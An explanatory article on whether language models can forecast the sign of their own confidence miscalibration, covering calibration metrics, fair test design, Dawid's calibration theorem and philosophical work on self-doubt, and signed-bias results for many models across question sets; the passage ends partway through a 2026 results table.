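# Can an AI model forecast the direction of its own miscalibration?

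## What miscalibration is and what forecasting its direction means

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write text in reply to a prompt. It can answer a question and, if asked, state the probability that its answer is right. That probability, given in words ("almost certainly") or numbers, is the model's stated confidence. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model gives a 75% probability to each of a thousand answers and about 750 are right, it is well calibrated on those answers. If only 600 are right, it is overconfident, and if 900 are right, it is underconfident.

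Psychologists have studied people's calibration since the 1970s as part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models, reasoning that people who take advice from a model need to know when they can rely on it. A model's errors of confidence may follow a pattern. For example, its confidence might be too high in contract law and too low in school chemistry. If the model could predict that pattern, its users could correct for it before anyone had graded an answer. A prediction about the bias of the model's own stated confidence is called a second-order forecast, and it must at least include the direction of the bias, too high or too low.

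A model's bias depends on how researchers measure its confidence. Steyvers and Peters distinguish explicit confidence, which the model writes out, from implicit confidence, which researchers read off the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Implicit confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better. The scale also matters. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which more than three quarters of the confidences on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values, while a scale of 0 to 20 gave more informative confidences. A forecast of the bias must therefore refer to the same method used to measure it.

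### Bias, calibration error and discrimination

Take a domain, meaning a subject area or a kind of task, with $n$ questions. Let $c_i$ be the stated confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The signed bias is mean stated confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

A positive value means overconfidence and a negative value underconfidence. The direction of miscalibration is the sign of this number.

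Computer scientists often report a different quantity, the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort the answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, drop the sign of the gap, and average over the bins, giving each bin $B_m$ a weight equal to its share $n_m/n$ of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

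The absolute value in the ECE removes the direction of the miscalibration. For this reason, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports the signed bias, a measure borrowed from psychology.

An invented example with two domains of equal size makes the difference plain. The model states 0.80 on every question in both.

| | Stated confidence | Share right | Signed bias | ECE |
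|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 0.80 | 65% | +0.15 | 0.15 |
| Domain B | 0.80 | 95% | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| A and B pooled | 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The two domains have the same ECE, although a user should trust the model less than its confidence suggests in one and more in the other. Pooling them even makes the model appear perfectly calibrated, because every answer falls in the same bin and the excess in A cancels the shortfall in B. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) warns of this effect for classifiers in general.

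Now change domain B so that the model states 0.70 there and is right 85% of the time. The pooled bias is still zero, but the answers fall into different bins and the pooled ECE is 0.15. *Overconfidence is Key* (2024) illustrates an extreme case of this kind, with a net error of zero and an ECE of 60 percentage points. How often such cancelling happens is an empirical matter. In the experiments of *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), on neural networks that handle uncertainty by Bayesian methods, it was rare, since most models leaned one way on nearly all their predictions. (Both works count underconfidence as positive, the reverse of the convention here.)

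*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for yes-or-no predictions, the average absolute calibration error is the sum of an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The signed bias is the overconfident part minus the underconfident part. In the altered example each part is 0.075, so the total error is 0.15 and the bias is zero. In the original example both parts are zero, because the method groups answers only by stated confidence, which is 0.80 throughout. The two errors appear only when answers are also grouped by domain, so a question about direction has to be asked separately for each domain.

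Discrimination, a separate property, is how well a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In domain A the AUROC is 0.5, because the model states 0.80 on everything. If it stated 0.65 on everything, its bias would be zero but its AUROC would still be 0.5. A model can also discriminate perfectly and still be biased. If it states 0.99 on every right answer and 0.90 on every wrong one, and is right 65% of the time, its AUROC is 1 and its bias is about +0.31. Liu and colleagues caution that the ECE mixes the general level of confidence with discrimination, and that the AUROC partly reflects how good the model is at the task.

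### Naming the sign, estimating the size, changing the confidence

A model that "knows" it is overconfident in some domain might be able to do any of three things, each scored differently. It might name the sign of its bias, which is scored by the share of domains where it names the right sign. It might estimate the size, for example by predicting that its confidence will run 15 points too high, which is scored by the average distance between forecast and measured bias. Or it might change its stated confidence, for example from 0.80 to nearer 0.65, which is scored by the bias that remains. A researcher can also derive the model's forecast of the size indirectly, by asking it to predict what share of a set of questions it will get right (an aggregate estimate) and subtracting that share from its mean confidence.

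Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. If the bias is $b$ and the model lowers its confidence by $d$, the new bias is $b - d$. This is smaller in size than $b$ only when $d$ has the same sign as $b$ and is less than twice its size. In domain A, where the bias is +0.15, a cut of 0.10 leaves +0.05. A cut of 0.40 leaves −0.25, a larger error than the original, even though the model had the direction right. A model may also forecast its bias accurately when asked but keep stating 0.80 when it answers questions.

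The direction of miscalibration is easier to learn than its exact size, at least for a statistician with graded answers. Berta and colleagues show that a correction rule recovers all of a classifier's average absolute calibration error if it moves every prediction in the right direction. To recover all of the squared error, it must move each prediction to the right value. In their tests on two-class data, where they knew the true error, their estimator recovered a median of 84% of the absolute error but only 37% of the squared error. These tests used ordinary classifiers on tabular data, and the statistician already had the results, so the finding is at most a hint about what a language model could forecast about its own miscalibration.

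None of the three abilities requires the model to know which individual answers are wrong. A model could correctly predict that 35 of its next 100 answers in domain A will be wrong without knowing which 35. It could also be very good at picking out its doubtful answers and still be far too confident overall. A model's AUROC, whether high or low, is therefore not evidence of whether it can forecast its bias.

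### What a fair test needs

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether its confidence will run too high or too low in each of many domains, and the model is right 80% of the time. How impressive that is depends on how often the model is overconfident across those domains. If the model is overconfident in 80% of them, a program that always answers "overconfident" would also score 80%, without any self-knowledge.

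The test must therefore include domains of both signs, and its scoring must give the two signs equal weight. Suppose a model is overconfident in 16 of 20 domains and underconfident in the other 4. If it always forecasts overconfidence, it is right on 16 domains. If it correctly forecasts 13 of the 16 and 3 of the 4, it is also right on 16, but it has told the domains apart to some degree. Averaging the hit rates for the two signs gives 50% in the first case and 78% in the second.

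When every model errs in the same direction, no scoring rule can distinguish skill at forecasting that direction from always giving the same answer. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 Python programming tasks, and every model overestimated it. The study shows how large the bias is, but always answering "overconfident" would have been correct for every model. A similar problem arises in studies with many domains. *LADDER* (2026), which examines domain-level self-assessment in 18 models, includes a baseline that gives every domain the same value. Such a baseline can do well on the main score by getting the overall level right, so *LADDER* also reports a separate error for the shape of the profile across domains.

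The measured signs have to be reliable too. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 75%, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.04, so a measured bias of +0.03 could easily have the wrong sign. With 300 questions, this variation falls to 0.025. Domains with a bias close to zero need even more questions, or the researcher should exclude them by a rule fixed in advance.

Forecasts must come before results, which can be hard to ensure because a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it replies, may work through the questions when asked how it will do on them. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found that this happened on mathematics problems and made the models appear to have self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues prevented it on their single-step tasks by setting the models' reasoning budget to zero. The researcher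 also has to settle the prompts and scoring before looking at the domains used for the final test. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether models can predict their own behavior. They chose their settings on one part of the data, wrote down their claims, and then scored the rest once.

The simplest comparison for a model's forecast is the constant answer "overconfident". A stronger one is a rule that predicts overconfidence in hard domains and underconfidence in easy ones. This pattern is known as the hard-easy effect, so the rule could do well without any information about the particular model. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, question by question, whether they could answer. On factual questions, the replies mostly followed a single scale of difficulty shared by all the models, which differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Models also tend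 to be accurate in the same subjects. In Blandfort and Pawar's data, the average accuracy of other models across subjects correlated at 0.83 with the accuracy of the model under study. The model's own forecast, made after it had seen the exact questions, correlated at 0.43.

Accuracy is only one part of the signed bias, and the other part may be more specific to the model. Moran and Whiting found that a model that readily said yes on one benchmark tended to do so on others. A model could in principle know this about itself, but so could an outsider who had seen a sample of its replies. The last comparison is therefore a different model's forecast of the bias of the model under study. Both models must have the same information: the description of the domain, the sample questions and, if the test supplies one, the record of past answers.

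*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that only an advantage over such an outsider counts as introspection. The advantage would show that a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer of its behavior lacks. Such an advantage has been hard to find so far. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) report that a model generally predicts whether its own answers are correct no better than an unrelated model does. Outsiders can also forecast well in absolute terms. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), a language model estimated another system's accuracy before seeing any results, and its estimate was as accurate as one based on grading four to eight of that system's answers.

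A model's forecast of its own miscalibration can be useful even if an outside model forecasts it equally well. For example, a correct warning that a model will be overconfident in contract law helps its users whichever model gives it. But users would then have a reason to ask the outside model, because the way a question refers to its subject can bias the answer. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted higher scores on a capability test when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

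Few published studies meet all these conditions. Michael and colleagues used question sets that showed overconfidence and others that showed underconfidence, but did not ask the models to forecast which would occur. Blandfort and Pawar included the controls, but their models predicted rates of behavior and accuracy, not the bias of their own confidence. *LADDER* may come closest, since it reports signed bias and domain profiles for many models. However, it studies self-assessment under noisy feedback, and a model forecasting before any results would have no feedback.

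## Whether a forecaster can expect its own bias, in theory

Any test of second-order forecasts relies on the assumption that a forecaster can expect its own confidence to be biased. Yet it seems that a rational forecaster never could, because it should already have removed any bias it can foresee. Suppose a lawyer is 80% sure of each of her answers on contract law, but believes that only 65% of them will turn out right. She then thinks a typical answer has a 65% chance of being right, so she has no reason to keep saying 80%. Once she says 65%, she no longer expects to be overconfident.

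The argument is correct for an ideal forecaster, and the proof is short. But it relies on some assumptions that a language model does not meet.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects no bias

Statisticians call an agent coherent if its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Let $J$ be everything such an agent knows when it forecasts its bias in a domain, and let $I_i$ be everything it knows later, when it states its confidence in answer $i$. As before, $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the agent's probability that the answer is right equals its expected value of $y_i$. Suppose the agent states exactly that probability, $c_i = E[y_i \mid I_i]$, and forgets nothing in between, so that $I_i$ includes $J$. Averaging over all that the agent might learn before it answers gives

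$$E[c_i \mid J] = E\bigl[\,E[y_i \mid I_i] \mid J\,\bigr] = E[y_i \mid J].$$

The expected gap between confidence and outcome is therefore zero for every answer. The signed bias is the average of these gaps, so its expected value is also zero. This holds for any domain the agent can pick out in advance, whether or not the questions are independent. It does not hold for a forecast made after the last answer. By then the agent may have noticed that question 40 reveals the answer to question 3, and it can coherently think that its earlier confidence was too high.

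An agent whose expected bias is zero can still sometimes forecast the direction of its miscalibration. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on one disputed legal doctrine, and an agent is 70% sure it has the doctrine right. It states a confidence of 0.70 on every question. There is a 0.7 probability that all its answers are right, which gives a bias of −0.30, and a 0.3 probability that they are all wrong, which gives a bias of +0.70. The expected bias is zero, but the agent knows for certain that it will be miscalibrated, and it can forecast underconfidence with a 70% chance of being correct. It would get credit for that forecast on a test that scores only the sign of the bias, even though it has no reason to change any of its stated confidences.

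The example works because the answers are right or wrong together and the agent learns no results along the way. Kadane and Lichtenstein give the general condition in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982). Without feedback on outcomes, a coherent person expects to be well calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. Doubting one's own calibration is enough to make the events dependent, as Harrison argued in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977). If the lawyer suspects that she is overconfident, learning that one answer was wrong would strengthen the suspicion and so make her think her other answers less likely to be right.

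### Dawid's theorem and the replies to it

With feedback, the conclusion is much stronger. In 1982 Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a weather forecaster who states each day the probability of rain tomorrow, knowing how all the earlier forecasts turned out. Someone then selects a test set of days. The selection may follow any rule that uses only what was known before each day's weather, such as "every day with a forecast near 30%". Let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast over the selected days up to day $k$, and $p_k$ the share of those days on which it rained. Dawid proved that if the selection goes on forever, a coherent forecaster gives probability one to

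$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0.$$

The difference $\pi_k - p_k$ is the signed bias on the selected days. The forecaster is certain that it will have no bias in the long run on any subset of days that could have been chosen in advance. In the proof, each day's gap between outcome and forecast has an expected value of zero, given the past. Dawid divides each gap by the number of days selected so far and shows that the sum of these terms converges to a finite value, so the average gap tends to zero.

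Dawid found the consequences hard to accept. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. An onlooker would conclude that the forecaster guesses too low. But the forecaster already knew the record when naming today's figure, so the record is not new evidence against that figure. A coherent forecaster, Dawid wrote, "must completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated". Adjusting the forecasts to fit the record would be incoherent, because the forecaster would be giving the same event two probabilities based on the same information.

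No sensible person is that sure of their own calibration, and Dawid took the theorem as a reason to doubt that coherence is always the right standard. He favored a version of Cromwell's rule, which says not to assign probability zero to anything that could really happen, including miscalibration. He advised forecasters to hold their probabilities tentatively and revise them when they fail, although he conceded that this is incoherent and doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but was less troubled by it, because the certainty concerns the infinitely distant future, when the forecaster expects to have learned all there is to learn about predicting the next day's rain. He also pointed out that the theorem requires a great deal of the forecaster, including a perfect memory and a plan for responding to every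 possible discovery.

Dawid had left open whether some coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, which would have resolved the conflict. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled this out by constructing weather that makes any given forecaster miscalibrated. Whenever the forecast is $x$, it rains with probability $x + \tfrac{1}{2}$ if $x$ is at most one half and $1 - x$ if $x$ is larger, so the probability of rain never equals the forecast. For example, it rains 80% of the time after a forecast of 30%, and 20% of the time after a forecast of 80%.

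Mark Schervish, replying to Oakes in the same year, proved that uncountably many sequences of outcomes defeat every forecasting method that a computer could carry out, according to Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013). Dawid answered that these sequences are still negligible in one sense, because any computable coherent forecaster gives them a combined probability of zero. Belot replied with a proof that, by a standard topological measure of size, a forecaster fails on all but a rare set of sequences. Randomizing partly solves the problem. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. The opponent always beats a forecaster who may not randomize, but one who chooses each forecast by a random draw can be sure of long-run calibration if the opponent cannot react to the draw.

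Dawid's theorem describes what a coherent forecaster believes about itself, and the replies show that this belief can be badly wrong. The replies give no reason to expect an error in one direction over the other. They also assume weather that depends on the forecasts and works against them, whereas a fixed set of exam questions stays the same regardless of the confidence stated.

### Correcting confidence by one's own reliability

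People do learn that they are overconfident, and it seems rational for them to act on it. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush surveys attempts to make sense of this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*. In one of her examples, a doctor has just made a diagnosis when someone points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. The doctor should probably lower her confidence. But until she does, she cannot believe that her present confidence is too high if she is coherent and knows exactly what she believes. The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga therefore hold that she should conclude only that she *was* unreliable, and revise. Roush objects that a belief about the doctor's past self gives her no reason to change what she thinks now.

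Roush's own solution separates the doctor's confidence from her reliability, the objective probability that she is right when she has that confidence. Let $R$ be the statement that the diagnosis is right, $P$ her confidence and $PR$ the objective probability. If her confidence is $x$, and the objective probability of $R$ when she is that confident is $y$, her confidence should become $y$:

$$P\bigl(R \mid P(R)=x \text{ and } PR(R \mid P(R)=x)=y\bigr) = y.$$

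The derivation has two steps. First, her confidence is $x$, and the objective probability is $y$ whenever her confidence is $x$, so the objective probability is $y$. Second, her confidence should become $y$ by the Principal Principle, a widely accepted rule that one's confidence in something should equal what one takes its objective probability to be. Because confidence and reliability are separate quantities, a person can believe that hers differ without contradiction, as long as she is not completely certain of both. But the principle then requires her to correct her confidence. The lawyer should lower hers from 0.80 to 0.65. If she had learned that her answers at 0.80 are right 95% of the time, she should have raised it to 0.95. The rule thus allows her to expect a bias only from when she gets evidence about her reliability until she makes the correction. After that she again expects no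 bias, as the proof requires.

Simpler versions of the idea discard too much information. Under one of them, a person's confidence in any conclusion should equal their general reliability. Suppose Anton and Ana reason from the same evidence to opposite conclusions, Anton correctly and Ana incorrectly. If both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time, both must become 60% confident, so Anton gains nothing from having reasoned well. Applied to a whole domain, this version would replace every confidence with the domain's accuracy, which removes the bias but also reduces the AUROC to 0.5. Roush's rule instead corrects each confidence using a curve that gives the reliability at each level of confidence. A 0.90 and a 0.60 can therefore be corrected by different amounts, or even in different directions, and remain different.

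One weakness of the rule is that no one could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of their curve for a particular kind of question. In the version given in *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* (Roush 2017), the rule also holds only when the person has no further evidence that bypasses it. For example, a lawyer who has seen the answer key should ignore her track record. Schoenfield (2022) raises the more general problem that a person who aims only at accuracy cannot justify giving in to some doubts about herself and not to others. On this view, she has no more reason to give in to doubts from a poor track record than to doubts from a bare reminder that she could be mistaken. The track record is still more useful for correcting a bias, because it shows the bias's direction and size and the reminder shows neither.

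The lawyer's estimate of her own reliability is also a judgment that may be wrong, which threatens a regress of doubts. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that each such doubt weakens the original belief until nothing is left. If every round cut her confidence by a tenth, 18 rounds would take it from 0.65 to below 0.10. The usual reply is that doubting an estimate does not mean thinking it too high. If her reliability might equally well be 0.60 or 0.70, her best estimate is still 0.65. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, argue that it takes close attention to the details to tell whether a skeptical problem arises at all. Peter Millican, in *Hume's pivotal argument, and his supposed obligation of reason* (2018), denies that reason obliges anyone to start the series of doubts. In practice, a second correction is justified only by evidence that the corrected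 confidences are still too high or too low on average.

A further obstacle is that blanket corrections, such as "treat every 80% as 70%", cannot keep coherent probabilities coherent, as Kadane and Fischhoff (2013) prove in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*. Suppose exactly one of ten events will happen, and each has probability 0.1. If a rule $f$ adjusts each probability in a way that depends only on its value, all ten become $f(0.1)$. They must still add up to 1, so $f(0.1) = 0.1$. The probability that one of any three of these events happens was 0.3 before the adjustment and is $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ after it, so $f(0.3) = 0.3$. The same reasoning with more, less likely events shows that $f$ leaves every rational number between 0 and 1 unchanged.

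The proof does not rule out a correction that depends on what the probability is about. For example, a forecaster who predicts rain too often can lower 80% for rain to 70% and raise 20% for no rain to 30%, so that the two still sum to 100%. A correction that applies only to "my answer is right" in contract law is also of this kind. Kadane and Fischhoff mention another case the proof does not cover, in which the numbers are not probabilities but only responses on a scale that looks like a probability scale.

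### Why the puzzle need not bind a language model

That description may fit language models well. The proof of zero expected bias assumes that a stated confidence and a forecast of bias come from one coherent set of beliefs, but in a language model they can be two separate pieces of text. A model could give an average confidence of 80% on individual contract law questions, yet answer 65% when another prompt asks how often it is right about contract law. Liu and colleagues describe confidences bunching on three values, which also looks more like a habit of response than a set of exact probabilities. Similarly, people's estimates of how many answers they got right often differ from their average confidence.

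The proof also required that the agent forget nothing between its forecast and its answers. A model that answers each question in a fresh conversation does not see the forecast it gave in another. It may have learned in training that language models tend to be overconfident, and repeat this when asked about a domain, without adjusting the confidence it gives for a particular answer. It also lacks Dawid's feedback unless someone puts the results into the prompt. Dawid thought the dilemma would be harmless for a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users never regarded it as infallible and can adjust its outputs when it fails.

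A correct forecast is therefore possible, but not necessarily likely. When a model's predicted accuracy for a domain differs from its average confidence on single questions, the prediction may be the less accurate of the two. Suppose the model averages 80% confidence on single questions, predicts 65% accuracy for the domain, and then gets 85% right. It has implicitly forecast a bias of +0.15, but its true bias was −0.05. Correcting by its forecast would lower its average confidence to 65% and change the bias to −0.20, four times the original error.

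If a researcher asks for both the confidences and the forecast in the same prompt, the model may forecast overconfidence and then reasonably lower its confidences, so the forecast no longer applies to them. For example, if the model correctly forecasts a bias of +0.15 and then removes it entirely, the forecast will look wrong only because the model acted on it. The researcher therefore has to collect the original confidences separately, or state that the forecast refers to the confidences the model would have given without forecasting.

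### What knowing only the direction is worth

Suppose a model can name the sign of its bias fairly often but knows nothing about the size. Let the true bias in a domain have size $b$, and let the forecast name the right sign with probability $q$. A user moves every confidence in the domain by an amount $d$ against the forecast direction, down after a forecast of overconfidence and up after a forecast of underconfidence. If the forecast is right, the remaining bias has size $|b-d|$. If it is wrong, the bias grows to $b+d$. The expected squared bias is

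$$q(b-d)^2 + (1-q)(b+d)^2 = b^2 - 2bd(2q-1) + d^2.$$

The shift helps only if this is smaller than $b^2$, which requires $d$ to be below $2b(2q-1)$. The best shift is half that limit, $d = b(2q-1)$, and it lowers the squared bias by $b^2(2q-1)^2$. The results for a bias of 0.10 are as follows.

| Chance that the forecast sign is right | Best shift | Shift at which the benefit is gone | Expected squared bias after the best shift |
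|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0096 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0075 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.0036 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

A forecast that is right 60% of the time is nearly useless by this measure. If it is right 75% of the time, the user should move the confidences by only half the true bias. Moving them by the full 0.10 would remove the bias in three domains out of four but double it in the fourth, so the expected squared bias would be 0.0100, the same as with no shift. A user who cares about the size of the bias rather than its square, and so considers one bias of 0.20 no worse than two of 0.10, would still choose the full shift, because it halves the expected size from 0.10 to 0.05.

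The same calculation applies to the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Write $t$ for the amount subtracted from every confidence, which is $d$ after a forecast of overconfidence and $-d$ after a forecast of underconfidence. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - t - y_i)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2 - 2t \cdot \text{bias} + t^2.$$

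The last two terms equal the change in the squared bias, because $(\text{bias} - t)^2 = \text{bias}^2 - 2t \cdot \text{bias} + t^2$. In the example, the expected Brier score therefore falls by the same 0.0025. This holds as long as the shift doesn't push any confidence below 0 or above 1. A confidence of 0.98 cannot rise by 0.05, and capping it at 1 changes the calculation.

The gain is small relative to the total score. A model that states 0.75 on every question and is right 65% of the time has a Brier score of 0.2375. The best shift based on a 75% reliable forecast lowers the expected score to 0.2350, and perfect knowledge of the bias would lower it only to 0.2275. The remaining 0.2275 comes from not knowing which answers are wrong, and no uniform shift can reduce it. A uniform shift also leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same.

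The user also has to choose $d$ without knowing $b$. If the size of the bias varies between domains and the forecast is equally reliable in all of them, the best single shift is $2q-1$ times the average size. Suppose the bias is 0.02 in half the domains and 0.18 in the other half, with $q$ still at 0.75. The best shift is again 0.05, and it lowers the average squared bias from 0.0164 to 0.0139. But in the domains with the small bias, the expected squared bias rises from 0.0004 to 0.0019. A forecast of direction is therefore more useful if the model can decline to give one where its bias is close to zero.

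These gains depend on how often the forecast is right, whatever its source. If a model is overconfident by 0.10 in three quarters of its domains and underconfident by 0.10 in the rest, always forecasting "overconfident" is right 75% of the time and lowers the expected squared bias from 0.01 to 0.0075 without any self-knowledge. A forecast that was right in 85% of the domains would lower it to 0.0051, and only the further reduction of 0.0024 would come from the model's ability to tell its domains apart.

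## Which way models err, and where

Models are underconfident often enough that a constant forecast of "overconfident", which takes no self-knowledge, can be beaten. Michael and colleagues, who committed to an analysis plan before collecting their data, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but this 9-point gap combines large errors in both directions.

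### Eleven models on six question sets

Five of the 11 were reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The other six were chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Newer models from the same makers have since superseded all 11. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave every option a probability, and its confidence was the probability it gave the option it chose. The table averages the published results over the 11 models. Biases are in percentage points and were rounded after subtraction.

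| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed bias | Models overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the US law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 | 10 of 11 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 52% | 69% | +17 | 11 of 11 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 82% | 92% | +10 | 10 of 11 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 | 7 of 11 |
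| SciQ | School science | 96% | 91% | −5 | 1 of 11 |
| SAT-EN | Reading questions from the US college admission test | 94% | 82% | −12 | 1 of 11 |

Whether a model was overconfident or underconfident depended much more on the question set than on the model. The size of the overall gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. If all six sets count equally, confidence is about 80% and accuracy about 73%.

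HaluEval differs slightly from the other sets because it measures how readily a model accepts an answer it is given. Each model saw a finished answer, presented as its own, and estimated how likely it was to be right. About half the answers were false by design, so accuracy was the same for every model and bias varied only with confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96% confidence in these answers, and o3 averaged 54%.

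### LifeEval

The other sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so they cannot show that difficulty causes the change in direction. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A typical question is at what age an American man will die, given that he has lived to at least 25. The model gives an age and the probability that the true age is within a given margin of it (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

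No real death is needed to score the reply, because US life tables give the true probability. If the person has sex $s$ and has reached age $a$, and the model guesses $\hat{y}$ with a margin of $r$ years, that probability is

$$p = \sum_{i=\hat{y}-r}^{\hat{y}+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s),$$

where $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, and $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess would achieve.

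The same models were overconfident when a task was hard and underconfident when it was easy. With a margin of 1 year, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%, about 25 points lower. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%, about 12 points higher.

The models guessed almost equally well. Ten of the 11 scored between 53.0% and 54.6%, and perfect guessing would have scored 56.8%. Their biases differed because their stated confidence differed. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 80% and Claude Sonnet 3.7's averaged 53%, although their scores were less than 2 points apart.

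Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test, with an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models. Their average signed bias was −0.7 points, compared with +13.7 for chat models. Their confidence also adjusted better to difficulty. When difficulty rose by 10 points, overconfidence rose by an average of 1.7 points in reasoning models and 7.3 in chat models. In Claude Haiku 3 it rose by 10 points, so the model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

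Some of this advantage may come from memory. A model used as a judge found clear use of specific life-table figures in at least half the replies of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It found almost no such use in the replies of the two Claude reasoning models, yet their ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were still lower than any chat model's. On other question sets, reasoning models could be badly miscalibrated in either direction. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was overconfident by 39 points on the LSAT puzzles, and o3 was underconfident by 22 points on SAT reading.

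### Why hard tasks bring overconfidence

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect in people in 1977. The simplest explanation, according to Michael and colleagues, is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Between the narrowest and widest margins in LifeEval, accuracy rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46, so confidence was too high at the narrowest margin and too low at the widest.

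A straight line between those two results crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 66% accuracy. On the other question sets the change comes at a higher accuracy, since the models were still overconfident by 10 points on BoolQ, where they were right 82% of the time. The hard-easy effect alone is not enough to predict how hard a task must be before models become overconfident.

Part of the effect is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time can be overconfident by at most 3 points but underconfident by much more. Chance also contributes, because lucky guesses on a set of questions make the set look easier and the model look underconfident. LifeEval avoids the problem of chance because the life tables fix the difficulty in advance.

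### Predicting direction from difficulty alone

Michael and colleagues report results for 66 combinations of model and question set, with overconfidence in 40 and underconfidence in 26. Always forecasting overconfidence is right in 40 of the 66, but it scores 50% when the two directions get equal weight. A second rule forecasts underconfidence on SciQ and SAT-EN, where the models' average accuracy was above 90%, and overconfidence on the other four sets. It uses no information about the particular model, yet it is right in 58 of the 66 and scores 86% with equal weights.

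Most of the rule's eight errors involve small biases. Four come from reasoning models that were underconfident on LifeEval by at most 4.2 points, and two come from the smaller Llama model, which was slightly overconfident on both easy sets. Among the 48 combinations with a bias of at least 5 points, the rule fails only for o3 on the LSAT puzzles. Seven of the models got fewer than half of those puzzles right, but o3 got 97% right and was underconfident by 15 points.

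A rule based on each model's own accuracy gets this case right. The rule forecasts underconfidence when a model is right more than 87% of the time, and overconfidence otherwise. It is correct in all 48 combinations with larger biases, and in 57 of all 66. However, the 87% cutoff was chosen to fit these results, which come from only six question sets, so measurements of newer models are a fairer test.

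### Signed measurements from 2026

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked which writer was a 17-year-old male, which a 28-year-old female and which a 45-year-old male. The task was deliberately misleading, because the youngest writer's answer was the most formal. When the models saw the answers without context, they ranged from strongly underconfident to extremely overconfident.

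| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | +1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | +10 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | +38 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | +60 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +65 |

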